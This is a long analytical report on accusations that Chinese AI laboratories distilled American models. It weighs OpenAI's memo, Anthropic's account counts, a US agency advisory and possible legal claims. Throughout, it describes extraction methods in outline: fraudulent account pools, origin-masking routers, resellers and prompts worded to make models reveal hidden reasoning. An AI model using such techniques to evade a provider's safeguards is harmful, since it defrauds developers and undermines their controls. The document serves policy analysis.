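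The history of the gap between American and Chinese models doesn't settle the question either. SCSP measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests into one score. By a rough reading of its chart, the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 26 points in September 2023. The lead shrank to about 3 points by January 2025, when R1 came out, then grew to about 9 by that November. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 158.

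Most of the narrowing therefore came before the very large campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026, so it is hard to attribute the narrowing to them. Chinese developers may have distilled American models earlier without anyone counting the exchanges. The smaller gap in 2026 is consistent with the official's theory, but better engineering or more computing power could also explain it. SCSP itself warns that "convergence does not establish causation."

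The public evidence better supports Toner's view. Distillation clearly helps, and it may help a great deal with particular skills such as programming, but Washington has not published the evidence needed to show that it is the main reason for China's progress.

The best evidence would come from the developers' own records, which would show how many answers from American models went into each stage of training and what the developers expected to gain from them. Toner urged the FBI and the intelligence agencies to look for emails, messages and memos about distillation plans. A developer could also largely determine how much the answers helped by training the same model twice, once with them and once without.

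Even that experiment's result would depend on what replaced the missing answers. Suppose an American model scores 80 on some test, a Chinese model trained on its answers scores 75, and the same Chinese model without them scores 65. Distillation has closed 10 points of a 15-point gap, or two thirds. But a developer without American answers would train on something else instead. If it used examples from its own models and reached 72, distillation has closed only 3 points of an 8-point gap. The official and the people close to Chinese developers could be judging the same model but making different assumptions about what its developer would have done otherwise.

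Outsiders could run a rough version of this test on a Chinese open-weight model if its developer also publishes the base model from before fine-tuning. They could fine-tune one copy of the base model on answers from an American model and another on answers from a Chinese one, then compare the results. This would measure how much the American answers add over the Chinese ones, but not how the developer trained its own model.

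Anthropic's new defences offer another test. If they have cut the reasoning that distillers collect by as much as Anthropic estimates, and distillation is the main reason for China's progress, future Chinese models should fall further behind, especially in the skills that distillers sought most. But in November 2026 the US government announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, which could have the same effect. Comparing Chinese developers would help separate the two causes, because a chip shortage should slow all of them, while the loss of Claude's reasoning should mainly hurt those that had relied on it.

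Toner advised Congress not to aim measures at distillation alone, because such measures could make American products harder to use and take staff away from work on other threats, such as Chinese use of AI in cyberattacks. She preferred measures that would help against several kinds of misuse, including clearer antitrust guidance. American developers already share some information about distillation, but their lawyers advise them to limit this sharing in case it breaks competition law.

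## What has OpenAI accused DeepSeek of?

OpenAI says that DeepSeek secretly collected answers from OpenAI's models to train its own. OpenAI first made the accusation in January 2025 and set it out most fully in a memo to Congress in February 2026. DeepSeek denies that its R1 model learned from reasoning written by OpenAI's models. Neither company has published the records that could settle the matter.

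### The first accusations

Days after R1's release, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Improperly Obtained OpenAI Data* (2025) reported, citing anonymous sources, that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people taking a large amount of data out through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024. The researchers were unsure who these people were but believed they might be linked to DeepSeek. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, was investigating jointly with the company.

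Heavy traffic does not show what the users did with the answers. DeepSeek had at least one use for OpenAI's models that involved no training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores on Arena-Hard, a test in which GPT-4 judges another model's answers. Arena-Hard and a similar test called AlpacaEval have about 1,300 questions between them, so testing a hundred versions of a model on both would take at least 130,000 requests. OpenAI could probably distinguish testing from the collection of training data, because a tester sends the same questions repeatedly, while someone building a training set wants many different ones. But OpenAI has not published a breakdown of the traffic.

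OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but gave no details. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge from OpenAI's models, according to the Taipei Times (2026). He didn't describe the evidence in the quoted remarks.

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report saying it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used "unlawful model distillation techniques" to create R1, according to *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026). Yusuf Mahmood, who works on AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, was testifying before the same committee.

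Politicians later dropped the word "likely". In a letter about Nvidia's chips, quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, cited the 2025 report and wrote that DeepSeek "steals intellectual property from frontier U.S. AI firms". After OpenAI's memo, he said that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

### DeepSeek's account of R1

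DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They accepted that R1's base model had learned from text on the web, including any written by AI.

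The paper and its supplement also explain where the training material came from.

| Material | Origin, according to DeepSeek |
|---|---|
| Pre-training text for the base model, V3-Base | Web pages and e-books, some containing answers by OpenAI's models |
| A few thousand worked examples | R1-Zero, an earlier model, with rewriting by people and language models |
| About 600,000 reasoning examples | An intermediate version of R1 |
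| About 200,000 other examples | Partly V3's fine-tuning data |

Mahmood told Congress that DeepSeek had probably used a few accounts to create a few thousand samples, and cited the R1 paper. The paper describes a few thousand examples but attributes them to R1-Zero. That attribution could be false, but the paper is not evidence for Mahmood's claim.

DeepSeek's denials cover only parts of its training. Its statement to the referees covers reasoning examples, but not ordinary answers about writing or general knowledge. In the *Nature* paper's supplement, DeepSeek says it "did not intentionally include synthetic data generated by OpenAI" during the "cooldown", the last part of pre-training. It also says more broadly that it used no synthetic data to train V3-Base. Neither supplement statement covers the later fine-tuning.

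The origin of the 200,000 examples unrelated to reasoning is therefore the least certain. DeepSeek took some of them from V3's fine-tuning data. In its technical report on V3, it said that its V2.5 model had written such answers and that people had checked them. Whether those answers derive from OpenAI's models then depends on what V2.5 was trained on. General tasks made up 22 per cent of R1's fine-tuning examples but only about 6 per cent of the tokens, because the answers were short. Even if OpenAI's models had written all of those answers, most of R1's fine-tuning material would have come from elsewhere.

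Outside experts found the denial credible but could not confirm it. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, could not completely rule out that R1 had learned from OpenAI's examples. But he said other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without those examples.

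The replications are important evidence because they do not depend on DeepSeek's honesty. They show that a laboratory could have trained R1 the way DeepSeek describes, but not that DeepSeek did.

They also leave open how much R1 owed to OpenAI through its base model. Subbarao Kambhampati, another referee, pointed out that reinforcement learning needs a model that already gets some answers right, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model gets no reward and learns nothing from it. DeepSeek had R1-Zero try each question 16 times. At the start of training it scored 15.6 per cent on AIME. If all the problems were equally hard, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts would be:

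1 − (1 − 0.156)^16 = 0.93

For a weaker model that succeeded only 1 per cent of the time, the chance would be 15 per cent, and it would learn nothing from most problems. Anything that strengthened V3-Base therefore made the later training more effective. DeepSeek credits the large amount of mathematics, code and written-out reasoning in the pre-training text. If OpenAI's answers were a useful part of that text, they helped R1 even if DeepSeek's denial is entirely true.

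DeepSeek has not released its training data, so outsiders can't check how much of it came from OpenAI's models. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company a score of zero on disclosure of how it acquires data. It also quotes DeepSeek as saying that it licenses some datasets from outside suppliers. A supplier could sell ChatGPT's answers to DeepSeek without DeepSeek opening an OpenAI account, although nobody has shown that this happened.

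### The memo of February 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House committee a memo called "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". The memo accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and other American laboratories, and said DeepSeek was using their models' answers to train R1's successor. DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

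In the memo, OpenAI makes four main claims about how the collection worked. Published descriptions of the memo include no account names, request logs or totals for any of these claims.

The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes OpenAI as saying it had "observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its restrictions. This is the most specific charge, because it names a company and implicates its staff. It depends on OpenAI having linked the accounts to DeepSeek correctly, and OpenAI did not explain how it made that link. A company email address would be strong evidence, but an IP address in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek has its offices, would be weak evidence.

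According to the memo, these accounts reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers that masked where the requests came from. A router forwards requests from many customers to various developers' models, and programmers often use one to avoid managing several accounts. Someone whom OpenAI would otherwise block has more reason to hide a request's origin, but hiding it also makes it harder to identify who sent the request. OpenAI may have recognised the users from earlier, undisguised activity, but it published nothing that would let others check.

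The memo also described networks of unauthorised resellers. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, interprets this as an accusation that DeepSeek relied on them. Bloomberg's report on the memo, which the Taipei Times carried, mentions the resellers but does not link them to DeepSeek.

OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to obtain outputs from American models in "programmatic ways". Nearly every API customer writes code that sends requests, so the accusation depends on what the code was for. OpenAI would not normally see the code itself. It would need to have found the program in public, received it from someone, or noticed a user pasting it into ChatGPT. OpenAI did not say which. Publishing even part of the code might have made the accusation more persuasive.

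OpenAI described "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" that go beyond copying answers. Mahmood explains that users also had OpenAI's models filter training data and imitate the feedback people give when rating a model's work. OpenAI can see such requests, and Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* lists scoring answers, extracting reasoning and producing large amounts of synthetic data among the warning signs the company looks for. But OpenAI can't see what happens after an answer leaves its servers, so it is inferring the rest of the pipeline. It also made this charge against several Chinese developers and some university laboratories, so it's less clear what DeepSeek itself did.

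Two Washington think tanks treated the memo as stronger evidence than it was. FDD summarized it under a heading about "new evidence", although the claims are OpenAI's own. In June, CNAS (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had "documented" large-scale collection by named Chinese companies. Anthropic had at least published counts of accounts and exchanges, but "alleged" would have been more accurate for OpenAI.

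### Copying or contamination?

Without access to OpenAI's logs or DeepSeek's data, people have looked for signs of copying in the models. The best-known sign is that DeepSeek's V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. Mahmood took this as proof of how much DeepSeek had distilled.

But V3 could also have learned to call itself ChatGPT from ordinary web pages. Since late 2022, people have posted huge numbers of ChatGPT conversations online, including many in which the model gives its name. When someone asks V3 which AI assistant it is, "ChatGPT" may be the most common answer in its training text. DeepSeek has acknowledged that V3-Base's training text contains unwanted material of this kind, which researchers call contamination.

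A sign that fits both explanations can't do much to decide between them. Suppose a model trained on deliberately collected answers has a 90 per cent chance of sometimes calling itself ChatGPT, and a model trained only on contaminated web pages has a 60 per cent chance. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should now put the probability of deliberate collection at:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60

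These percentages are invented, and the true ones could even support the opposite conclusion. A careful distiller would search its collected answers for the word "ChatGPT" and delete it, while a company that copied nothing might not think to check its data for the word. A model that gives its correct name also proves little, because developers can train it to do so. R1's fine-tuning data included questions about the model itself.

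A similar problem affects comparisons of style. FDD mentions that after DeepSeek updated R1 in 2025, some developers accused it of copying Google's Gemini. Favourite words and phrases can pass from one model to another through collected answers, but also through the many articles, programs and forum posts that people now write with AI.

FDD also thinks copying may help explain DeepSeek's low reported costs. DeepSeek says training R1 cost $294,000 on top of about $6 million for its base model. Nearly all of that $6 million went to pre-training, which answers from an API can't replace, so distillation would explain little of the low total.

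More broadly, Mahmood argues that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones, and that such a steady gap is very unlikely unless one side is copying the other. But Chinese developers also read American research papers and build on the same published methods, which would tend to keep them a similar distance behind. The gap was also not that steady. On the index Mahmood uses, it had nearly closed by January 2025 and then grew again.

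Better tests would look for details that a model is unlikely to have picked up from the web. OpenAI could include harmless but distinctive details in its answers to suspicious accounts, such as an invented name for a minor character in a story. If a later DeepSeek model repeated several of these details, and nobody had posted the answers online, contamination would be a poor explanation.

Researchers could also compare V3-Base with the finished V3, since DeepSeek published both. They would put new questions to GPT-4o and several other models, then measure how likely each version of V3 was to produce each answer. If V3-Base already favoured GPT-4o's answers, the preference came from pre-training, and web pages would be a plausible source. If the preference appeared only after fine-tuning, it came from material that DeepSeek selected. That would not prove DeepSeek had taken answers from OpenAI's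 API, because V2.5 could have acquired the same preference from the web and passed it on to V3.

The most conclusive method would be to compare OpenAI's logs with DeepSeek's training data. Language models choose their words partly at random, so they rarely give the same long answer twice. Suppose that at each step a model has a 90 per cent chance of choosing the same token as before. The chance that it repeats a 200-token answer exactly is:

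0.9^200 = 0.0000000007

That is less than one in a billion. If OpenAI sent such an answer only to a suspected DeepSeek account, and the same text appeared in DeepSeek's training data, someone almost certainly copied it from that account. Thousands of matches would also show how much DeepSeek had used. An independent auditor could run the comparison without showing either company the other's files. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a researcher who published a critique of the Nature paper calls for independent audits and mandatory documentation of training data.

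When DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI hid the full chain of thought of its o1 model and showed users only a summary. The web therefore contained little of o1's reasoning for DeepSeek to pick up by accident. But API customers couldn't easily collect it either, which makes it more plausible that R1 learned to reason mainly through its own training. Evidence that DeepSeek staff had found a way to extract the hidden reasoning would greatly weaken the company's denial.

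### OpenAI's interests

OpenAI has commercial reasons to accuse DeepSeek. It must recover billions of dollars of investment and charges for its best models, while DeepSeek gives its models away. OpenAI has also spent years asking Washington for favourable policies. In March 2025, it sent the White House a submission that presented American AI as a democratic alternative to "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". A memo accusing DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, of free-riding supports that message, and OpenAI sent it to a committee that had already found DeepSeek's guilt "highly likely". A paper from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the United States has used the issue of distillation to bring its own lawmakers and agencies into line.

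Critics also accuse OpenAI of hypocrisy. 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data* mocked the company for complaining that others used its data unfairly and without paying, when it had trained on other people's work in the same way. The criticism is a fair challenge to OpenAI's moral position, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek collected the answers.

American companies have used each other's models too. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, by a developer of the Allen Institute for AI's open Olmo models, calls distillation from closed models a long-standing grey area and says that Elon Musk's xAI distilled OpenAI's models. This makes OpenAI's focus on China look selective, but it also makes the accusation more believable, since DeepSeek would only have been doing what some of its competitors did.

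OpenAI's accusation could be true even though it serves the company's interests. Companies usually report wrongs done to them, and only OpenAI can see all the requests its models receive. Its interests are a reason to ask for evidence, not to assume that it has none. OpenAI would also lose credibility with Congress if it had invented the accusation. DeepSeek has an equally strong interest in denying it, because its reputation depends on having built R1 with its own methods.

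OpenAI has passed up at least one chance to repeat the accusation. In July 2026, several senior American officials publicly accused Chinese developers of stealing American technology. That week, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT systems, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). If OpenAI cared only about the political effect of its accusations, it would probably have agreed with the officials.

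### How strong is the case?

The best-established fact, which comes from DeepSeek itself, is that the text used to train V3-Base included many answers by OpenAI's models. R1 was built on V3-Base, so it almost certainly learned something from those answers, though how much is unknown.

People connected with DeepSeek probably also collected answers from OpenAI's models on purpose. Microsoft's researchers noticed suspicious traffic before R1 made DeepSeek famous, so they were not trying to excuse its success. OpenAI later described similar behaviour in more detail, and Anthropic separately accused DeepSeek of collecting answers from Claude. The three companies have financial ties and common interests, so their statements are not fully independent, but they were watching different systems or at different times.

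No public evidence shows that deliberately collected answers went into R1. The committee's "highly likely" is too strong on this point, because DeepSeek's published method can explain R1's reasoning and other laboratories have used it successfully. It is also unknown whether DeepSeek's managers ordered any collection, how many answers its staff obtained, and whether those answers noticeably improved its later models.

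## What did later accusations against Chinese developers add?

OpenAI's memo accused DeepSeek without giving any totals. Eleven days later, Anthropic published counts of accounts and exchanges for three Chinese developers, and by September it had accused seven. That same month, three US agencies made similar accusations against six companies. The later accusations are much more detailed than OpenAI's, but most of the detail still comes from records that only the accusers can see.

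### Anthropic's three cases of February 2026

Anthropic's announcement of 23 February covers about 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges. The company attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's share is therefore:

150,000 ÷ 16,550,000 = 0.009

The most famous of the three companies accounts for about 1 per cent of the exchanges. The model developer Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that datasets for supervised fine-tuning have contained roughly a million prompts. MiniMax therefore collected enough answers for a dozen such datasets.

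Anthropic said all three companies wanted the skills that set Claude apart, including writing code, using software tools and planning long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, for use in reinforcement learning. It also asked Claude to rewrite politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders, in forms acceptable to Chinese censors. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects. The accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to individual DeepSeek researchers.

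Moonshot AI was interested in data analysis, computer vision and agents that can operate a computer. It used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made them harder to recognise as one operation. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

MiniMax's campaign focused on programming and tool use. Anthropic identified MiniMax from metadata and shared infrastructure, then compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. Anthropic found the campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

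The quick move to a new model is weak evidence, because ordinary customers also switch when a better model appears. Metadata that leads to named researchers is stronger evidence, as are the requests about censorship, which few developers outside China would need. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in all three attributions but did not publish the metadata. It added that, in some cases, unnamed industry partners had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms.

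### Google's report

On 12 February, the day of OpenAI's memo, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that apparently aimed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google noticed the campaign in real time and said it had protected the model's hidden reasoning.

Lawfare, a website about law and national security, later listed Google alongside OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had reported distillation that month. But Google blamed private companies and researchers around the world, and named no Chinese developer. Google's report does name several China-based hacking groups, so Google was willing to accuse Chinese users of other kinds of misuse. The report's findings support the general claim that competitors try to copy leading models through an API, but they don't corroborate the charges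 against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or MiniMax.

Google considered 100,000 prompts worth a case study, and the campaign that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax was about 130 times as large.

### How many exchanges did Alibaba collect?

On 10 June, ahead of a hearing on AI, Anthropic wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and the senior Democrat of the Senate Banking Committee. The press obtained the letter two weeks later. In it, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The requests focused on software engineering and on reasoning through long tasks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest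 distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

In September Anthropic published a much higher figure for Alibaba, along with totals for four other companies. The figures cover periods of such different lengths that daily averages are easier to compare.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
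| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek no longer looks like a minor case. In two weeks of July, it allegedly generated about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to it in February, at more than half of Alibaba's average daily rate. Its total is far below Alibaba's partly because Anthropic's figure for DeepSeek covers a much shorter period.

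The two figures for Alibaba can't simply be added, because both include the weeks from 1 May to 5 June. If Anthropic counted the same traffic both times, the total from 22 April to the end of July is at least 151 million and at most about 180 million. Suppose the exchanges in the letter were spread evenly over its 45 days. Nine of those days were in April, so about 5.8 million exchanges came before the September report's period:

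151 million + 5.8 million ≈ 157 million

Under the same assumption, Alibaba would have averaged 640,000 exchanges a day until 5 June and about 2.3 million a day from then until the end of July. The campaign may have more than tripled in size after Anthropic told the senators about it in the letter, which would mean that Anthropic knew of the campaign and could not contain it. Or Anthropic may have later recognised traffic from May that it had missed, in which case its early counts can be much too low. Anthropic has not explained the difference.

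The letter and the September report also measure the number of accounts differently. The letter gives almost 25,000, while the September report gives more than 3,500 on the busiest days and nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools. These figures could be consistent, because Anthropic closes accounts and resellers replace them, so a campaign can go through 25,000 accounts in six weeks while using only a few thousand on any one day. At the peak, each account sent about 850 requests a day, and at that rate it would reach the letter's average of about 1,150 exchanges per account in less than two days. The September report doesn't give the size of the second pool or a total for the campaign, so outsiders can't confirm that the figures are consistent.

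News reports also differed on the number of campaigns. The French site Begeek counted five, while The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, a Reuters story, reported seven laboratories. Both numbers fit Anthropic's report, which accuses seven companies but gives totals for only the five in the table, about 190 million exchanges combined. The other two are SenseTime, which allegedly bought records of conversations, and MiniMax, which allegedly set up its own reselling service.

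### The joint advisory of September 2026

The NSA, CISA and the FBI published their advisory on 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report. The agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026), a notice from a security group for water utilities, lists the agencies' advisory as AA26-251A.

| Company | When | American models | What it allegedly took |
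|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Reasoning, legal skills, writing, agent functions |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service dialogue, image and character creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning, software engineering |
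| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT-5 series | Coding, agent functions |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude Opus, GPT-5.5 | Billions of tokens of data |

The last row relies partly on The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, which covers the accusations company by company.

The agencies infer from the size and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. But a large campaign shows that a company badly wanted the answers, not how much the answers improved its models.

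The agencies also wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence agencies conventionally use "likely" for a probability of roughly 55 to 80 per cent. The Next Web pointed out that being aware of a practice is different from directing it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* described the practice as "tacitly encouraged" by China's leaders, which is a stronger claim than awareness, since a government could know that companies break an American firm's terms of service and not care. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the allegations.

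The agencies recommend, among other measures, that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Google says it already has defences that can make a student model worse. The Next Web objected that a wrongly suspected customer would receive worse answers and have no way of knowing.

### Is the advisory independent evidence?

The advisory would be much stronger evidence if the agencies had reached their conclusions without relying on the American developers. Some of its contents go beyond what Anthropic has published. Anthropic has not accused StepFun, and its figures for Alibaba begin in April 2026, while the agencies describe distillation by Alibaba in late 2025. The agencies also list models made by OpenAI, Google and xAI.

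But those companies could have given the government their own records, and Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities. The NSA also intercepts foreign communications, so the agencies could have had evidence independent of Anthropic's logs, such as a message in which a DeepSeek manager discussed using Claude's answers. The agencies' accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI list models and skills without giving the source of this information, and they don't show whether the agencies had such a message.

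The agencies and Anthropic also differ about Moonshot AI. According to the advisory, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had made a similar accusation in June, CyberScoop reported. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, an attempt on Fable by Zhipu. It says most of the customer requests Moonshot forwarded went to Claude Opus. The government may have information that Anthropic lacked or left out, or one of the two accounts may be wrong. The disagreement suggests that the agencies did more than repeat Anthropic's findings.

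A more serious problem is that the advisory's list for DeepSeek includes models that came out too late. The agencies say that DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and they date R1 to early 2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. Even the oldest Claude model on the list, Claude 3.7, came out about a month after R1, so none of these models could have contributed to the original R1.

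The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek continued to update both models. In that case, most of the list is irrelevant to how DeepSeek built the model that made it famous. The list for Moonshot AI includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can use without an account. These details don't disprove the broader accusation, but they are a reason not to treat every claim in the advisory as fact.

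### Does an exchange prove that a company trained on it?

An exchange with a model proves only that someone sent a request and received an answer. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, notes that it is hard to tell from API traffic whether a user intends to train a model.

Anthropic's own cases include several uses of Claude that could help a competitor and would add to the count without adding an answer to a training set. Only some of these uses are distillation. Zhipu had Claude clean up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected, and 770,609 exchanges passed through this process in ten days. Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal systems for developing models. According to the advisory, MiniMax's programmers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for everyday software work.

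Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and showed customers the answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. If it had forwarded requests at that rate from May to July, the total would have been about 2.8 million, or 12 per cent of the 23 million exchanges attributed to it. Some of those answers may have served only to satisfy a customer.

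Other details are better evidence of training. Several of the laboratories worded their requests to make Claude write out reasoning it normally hides. Ordinary customers rarely need that, and certainly would not need it millions of times. Xiaomi allegedly replayed its own users' conversations through Claude and had Claude judge the quality of some answers. Most of this traffic began when a free trial of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro model was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to collect material.

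Anthropic may also have seen some of the training software. It says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to start and monitor training runs, which would have shown Anthropic the code and perhaps the results. Similar access might explain how Anthropic can state that Claude's reasoning went into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which request counts alone could not show. But Anthropic has not published any of the code, so readers cannot check what the code did.

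### What outsiders can check

Anthropic has published totals, dates, methods and a few example prompts, but not the logs or account details behind its attributions. The same September report printed domain names and an internet address used by a network of fake dating apps, but gave no such technical traces for the seven laboratories. Anthropic may not want to show the laboratories which accounts it recognised, but withholding these details also prevents security researchers from testing its conclusions.

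The claim that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek passed customers' requests to Claude is the easiest to investigate without Anthropic's help. Businesses that used Kimi in the summer of 2026 may have kept the answers. Researchers could compare those answers with ones from the real Kimi and from Claude, as Zhang and colleagues did with the models sold by resellers. DeepSeek allegedly passed on requests from people who used certain programming tools. If it still does this, a researcher could send the same questions with and without such a tool and see whether a different model seems to answer.

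Another piece of evidence is that some Chinese models call themselves Claude, which Lambert attributes to fine-tuning on Claude's text. Accidental training on conversations posted online is probably a weaker explanation here than it was for DeepSeek's V3 calling itself ChatGPT, because people have posted fewer conversations with Claude. But a developer could have bought Claude's text from a data vendor, so a model's use of the name doesn't show who collected the text.

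Some support comes from the technology writer Kevin Xu (2026), a critic of American policy. In *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?*, he describes visiting most of China's leading laboratories, including the three that Anthropic accused in February. Xu accepts that some of them distil American models without permission. He thinks they do so because China has no equivalent of the American companies that sell expert-written training data. One team told him that it had tried Chinese data vendors and found the quality poor. Xu thinks losing access to American models would set these laboratories back only temporarily, because China could build its own data industry.

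Xu expected distillation to matter most to independent laboratories such as DeepSeek and MiniMax. Laboratories inside large companies can draw on data from the rest of the business, and he noted that Anthropic had not caught any of them. He published this on 16 June, eight days before the press reported Anthropic's letter about Alibaba. The largest alleged campaign was thus attributed to the kind of company that, in his account, needed distillation least. Alibaba's shopping and cloud data may be a poor substitute for Claude's worked solutions to programming problems. If the attribution to Alibaba is correct, a shortage of data at small laboratories can't fully explain distillation.

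### Do the disclosures serve Anthropic's case for chip controls?

Critics say that Anthropic publishes these cases to influence policy, and its own documents give this claim some support. The February announcement includes a section on export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. Fox News, which obtained Anthropic's report before other outlets, opened its story with Washington's efforts to tighten those controls. According to the risk analysis company RANE (2026), Anthropic used the June letter to ask Congress to limit China's access to advanced American computing power and to clarify how far antitrust law lets American developers share information about distillation.

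Lambert's *The distillation panic*, on Interconnects, objects to the term "distillation attacks" because it confuses a normal training method with API abuse. He argues that this confusion is now driving bills in Congress that could hurt American companies building on Chinese models. A reader's response on the same site argues that concern about China gave Anthropic "cover" to ask Congress to back a clause that also binds American academics.

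Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of Chinese models does not prove, as some people believe, that chip controls have failed, because this progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It adds that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, so limiting the supply would slow both distillation and ordinary training.

The claim about progress is the weakest part of Anthropic's argument, because Anthropic counted what the companies collected but didn't measure what they gained from it. The claim about chips is partly right, since distillers still need chips for pre-training. But if distillation saves computing power, a company that relies on it can do more with the chips it already has, which makes the controls less effective. The argument is also hard to test, because Anthropic can credit the controls if Chinese models fall behind, or blame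 distillation and ask for stricter controls if they catch up.

The counts could still be accurate. Anthropic supported chip controls before it published any figures on distillation, so it didn't come up with the policy to fit the cases. It also named companies, products and dates, so the accused companies can use their own records to dispute specific claims.

The disclosures also have a downside for Anthropic. They show that large campaigns continued for months despite its defences, and the letter about Alibaba became public while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the stock market. In *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Jay Ritter, an expert on such sales, said the case could make Anthropic look strategically important or make investors doubt its future profits. He expected the doubts to matter more.

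Members of Congress could believe Anthropic's claims about Alibaba and still reject its proposed limit on chip sales, because the campaign Anthropic describes depended on thousands of false accounts, which such a limit would not have closed.

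## Is unauthorised distillation illegal, and what has Washington done?

No American law forbids distillation as such, and legal scholars doubt that a developer could win a case just because a rival trained on its model's answers. The developer would have a better chance if the rival had used false or stolen identities to get those answers. American developers have so far taken their complaints to Washington rather than to court. The government has accused Chinese companies, promised to help American ones and threatened sanctions, but it had apparently imposed none for distillation by early December 2026.

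### The possible claims

A developer that sued could try four main claims, and each requires different proof.

| Claim | What the developer must show |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The rival agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss |
| Copyright | The developer owns a copyright in the answers, and the rival copied protected material |
| Trade secrets | The information was valuable because it was secret, the developer took reasonable steps to protect it, and the rival got it by improper means |
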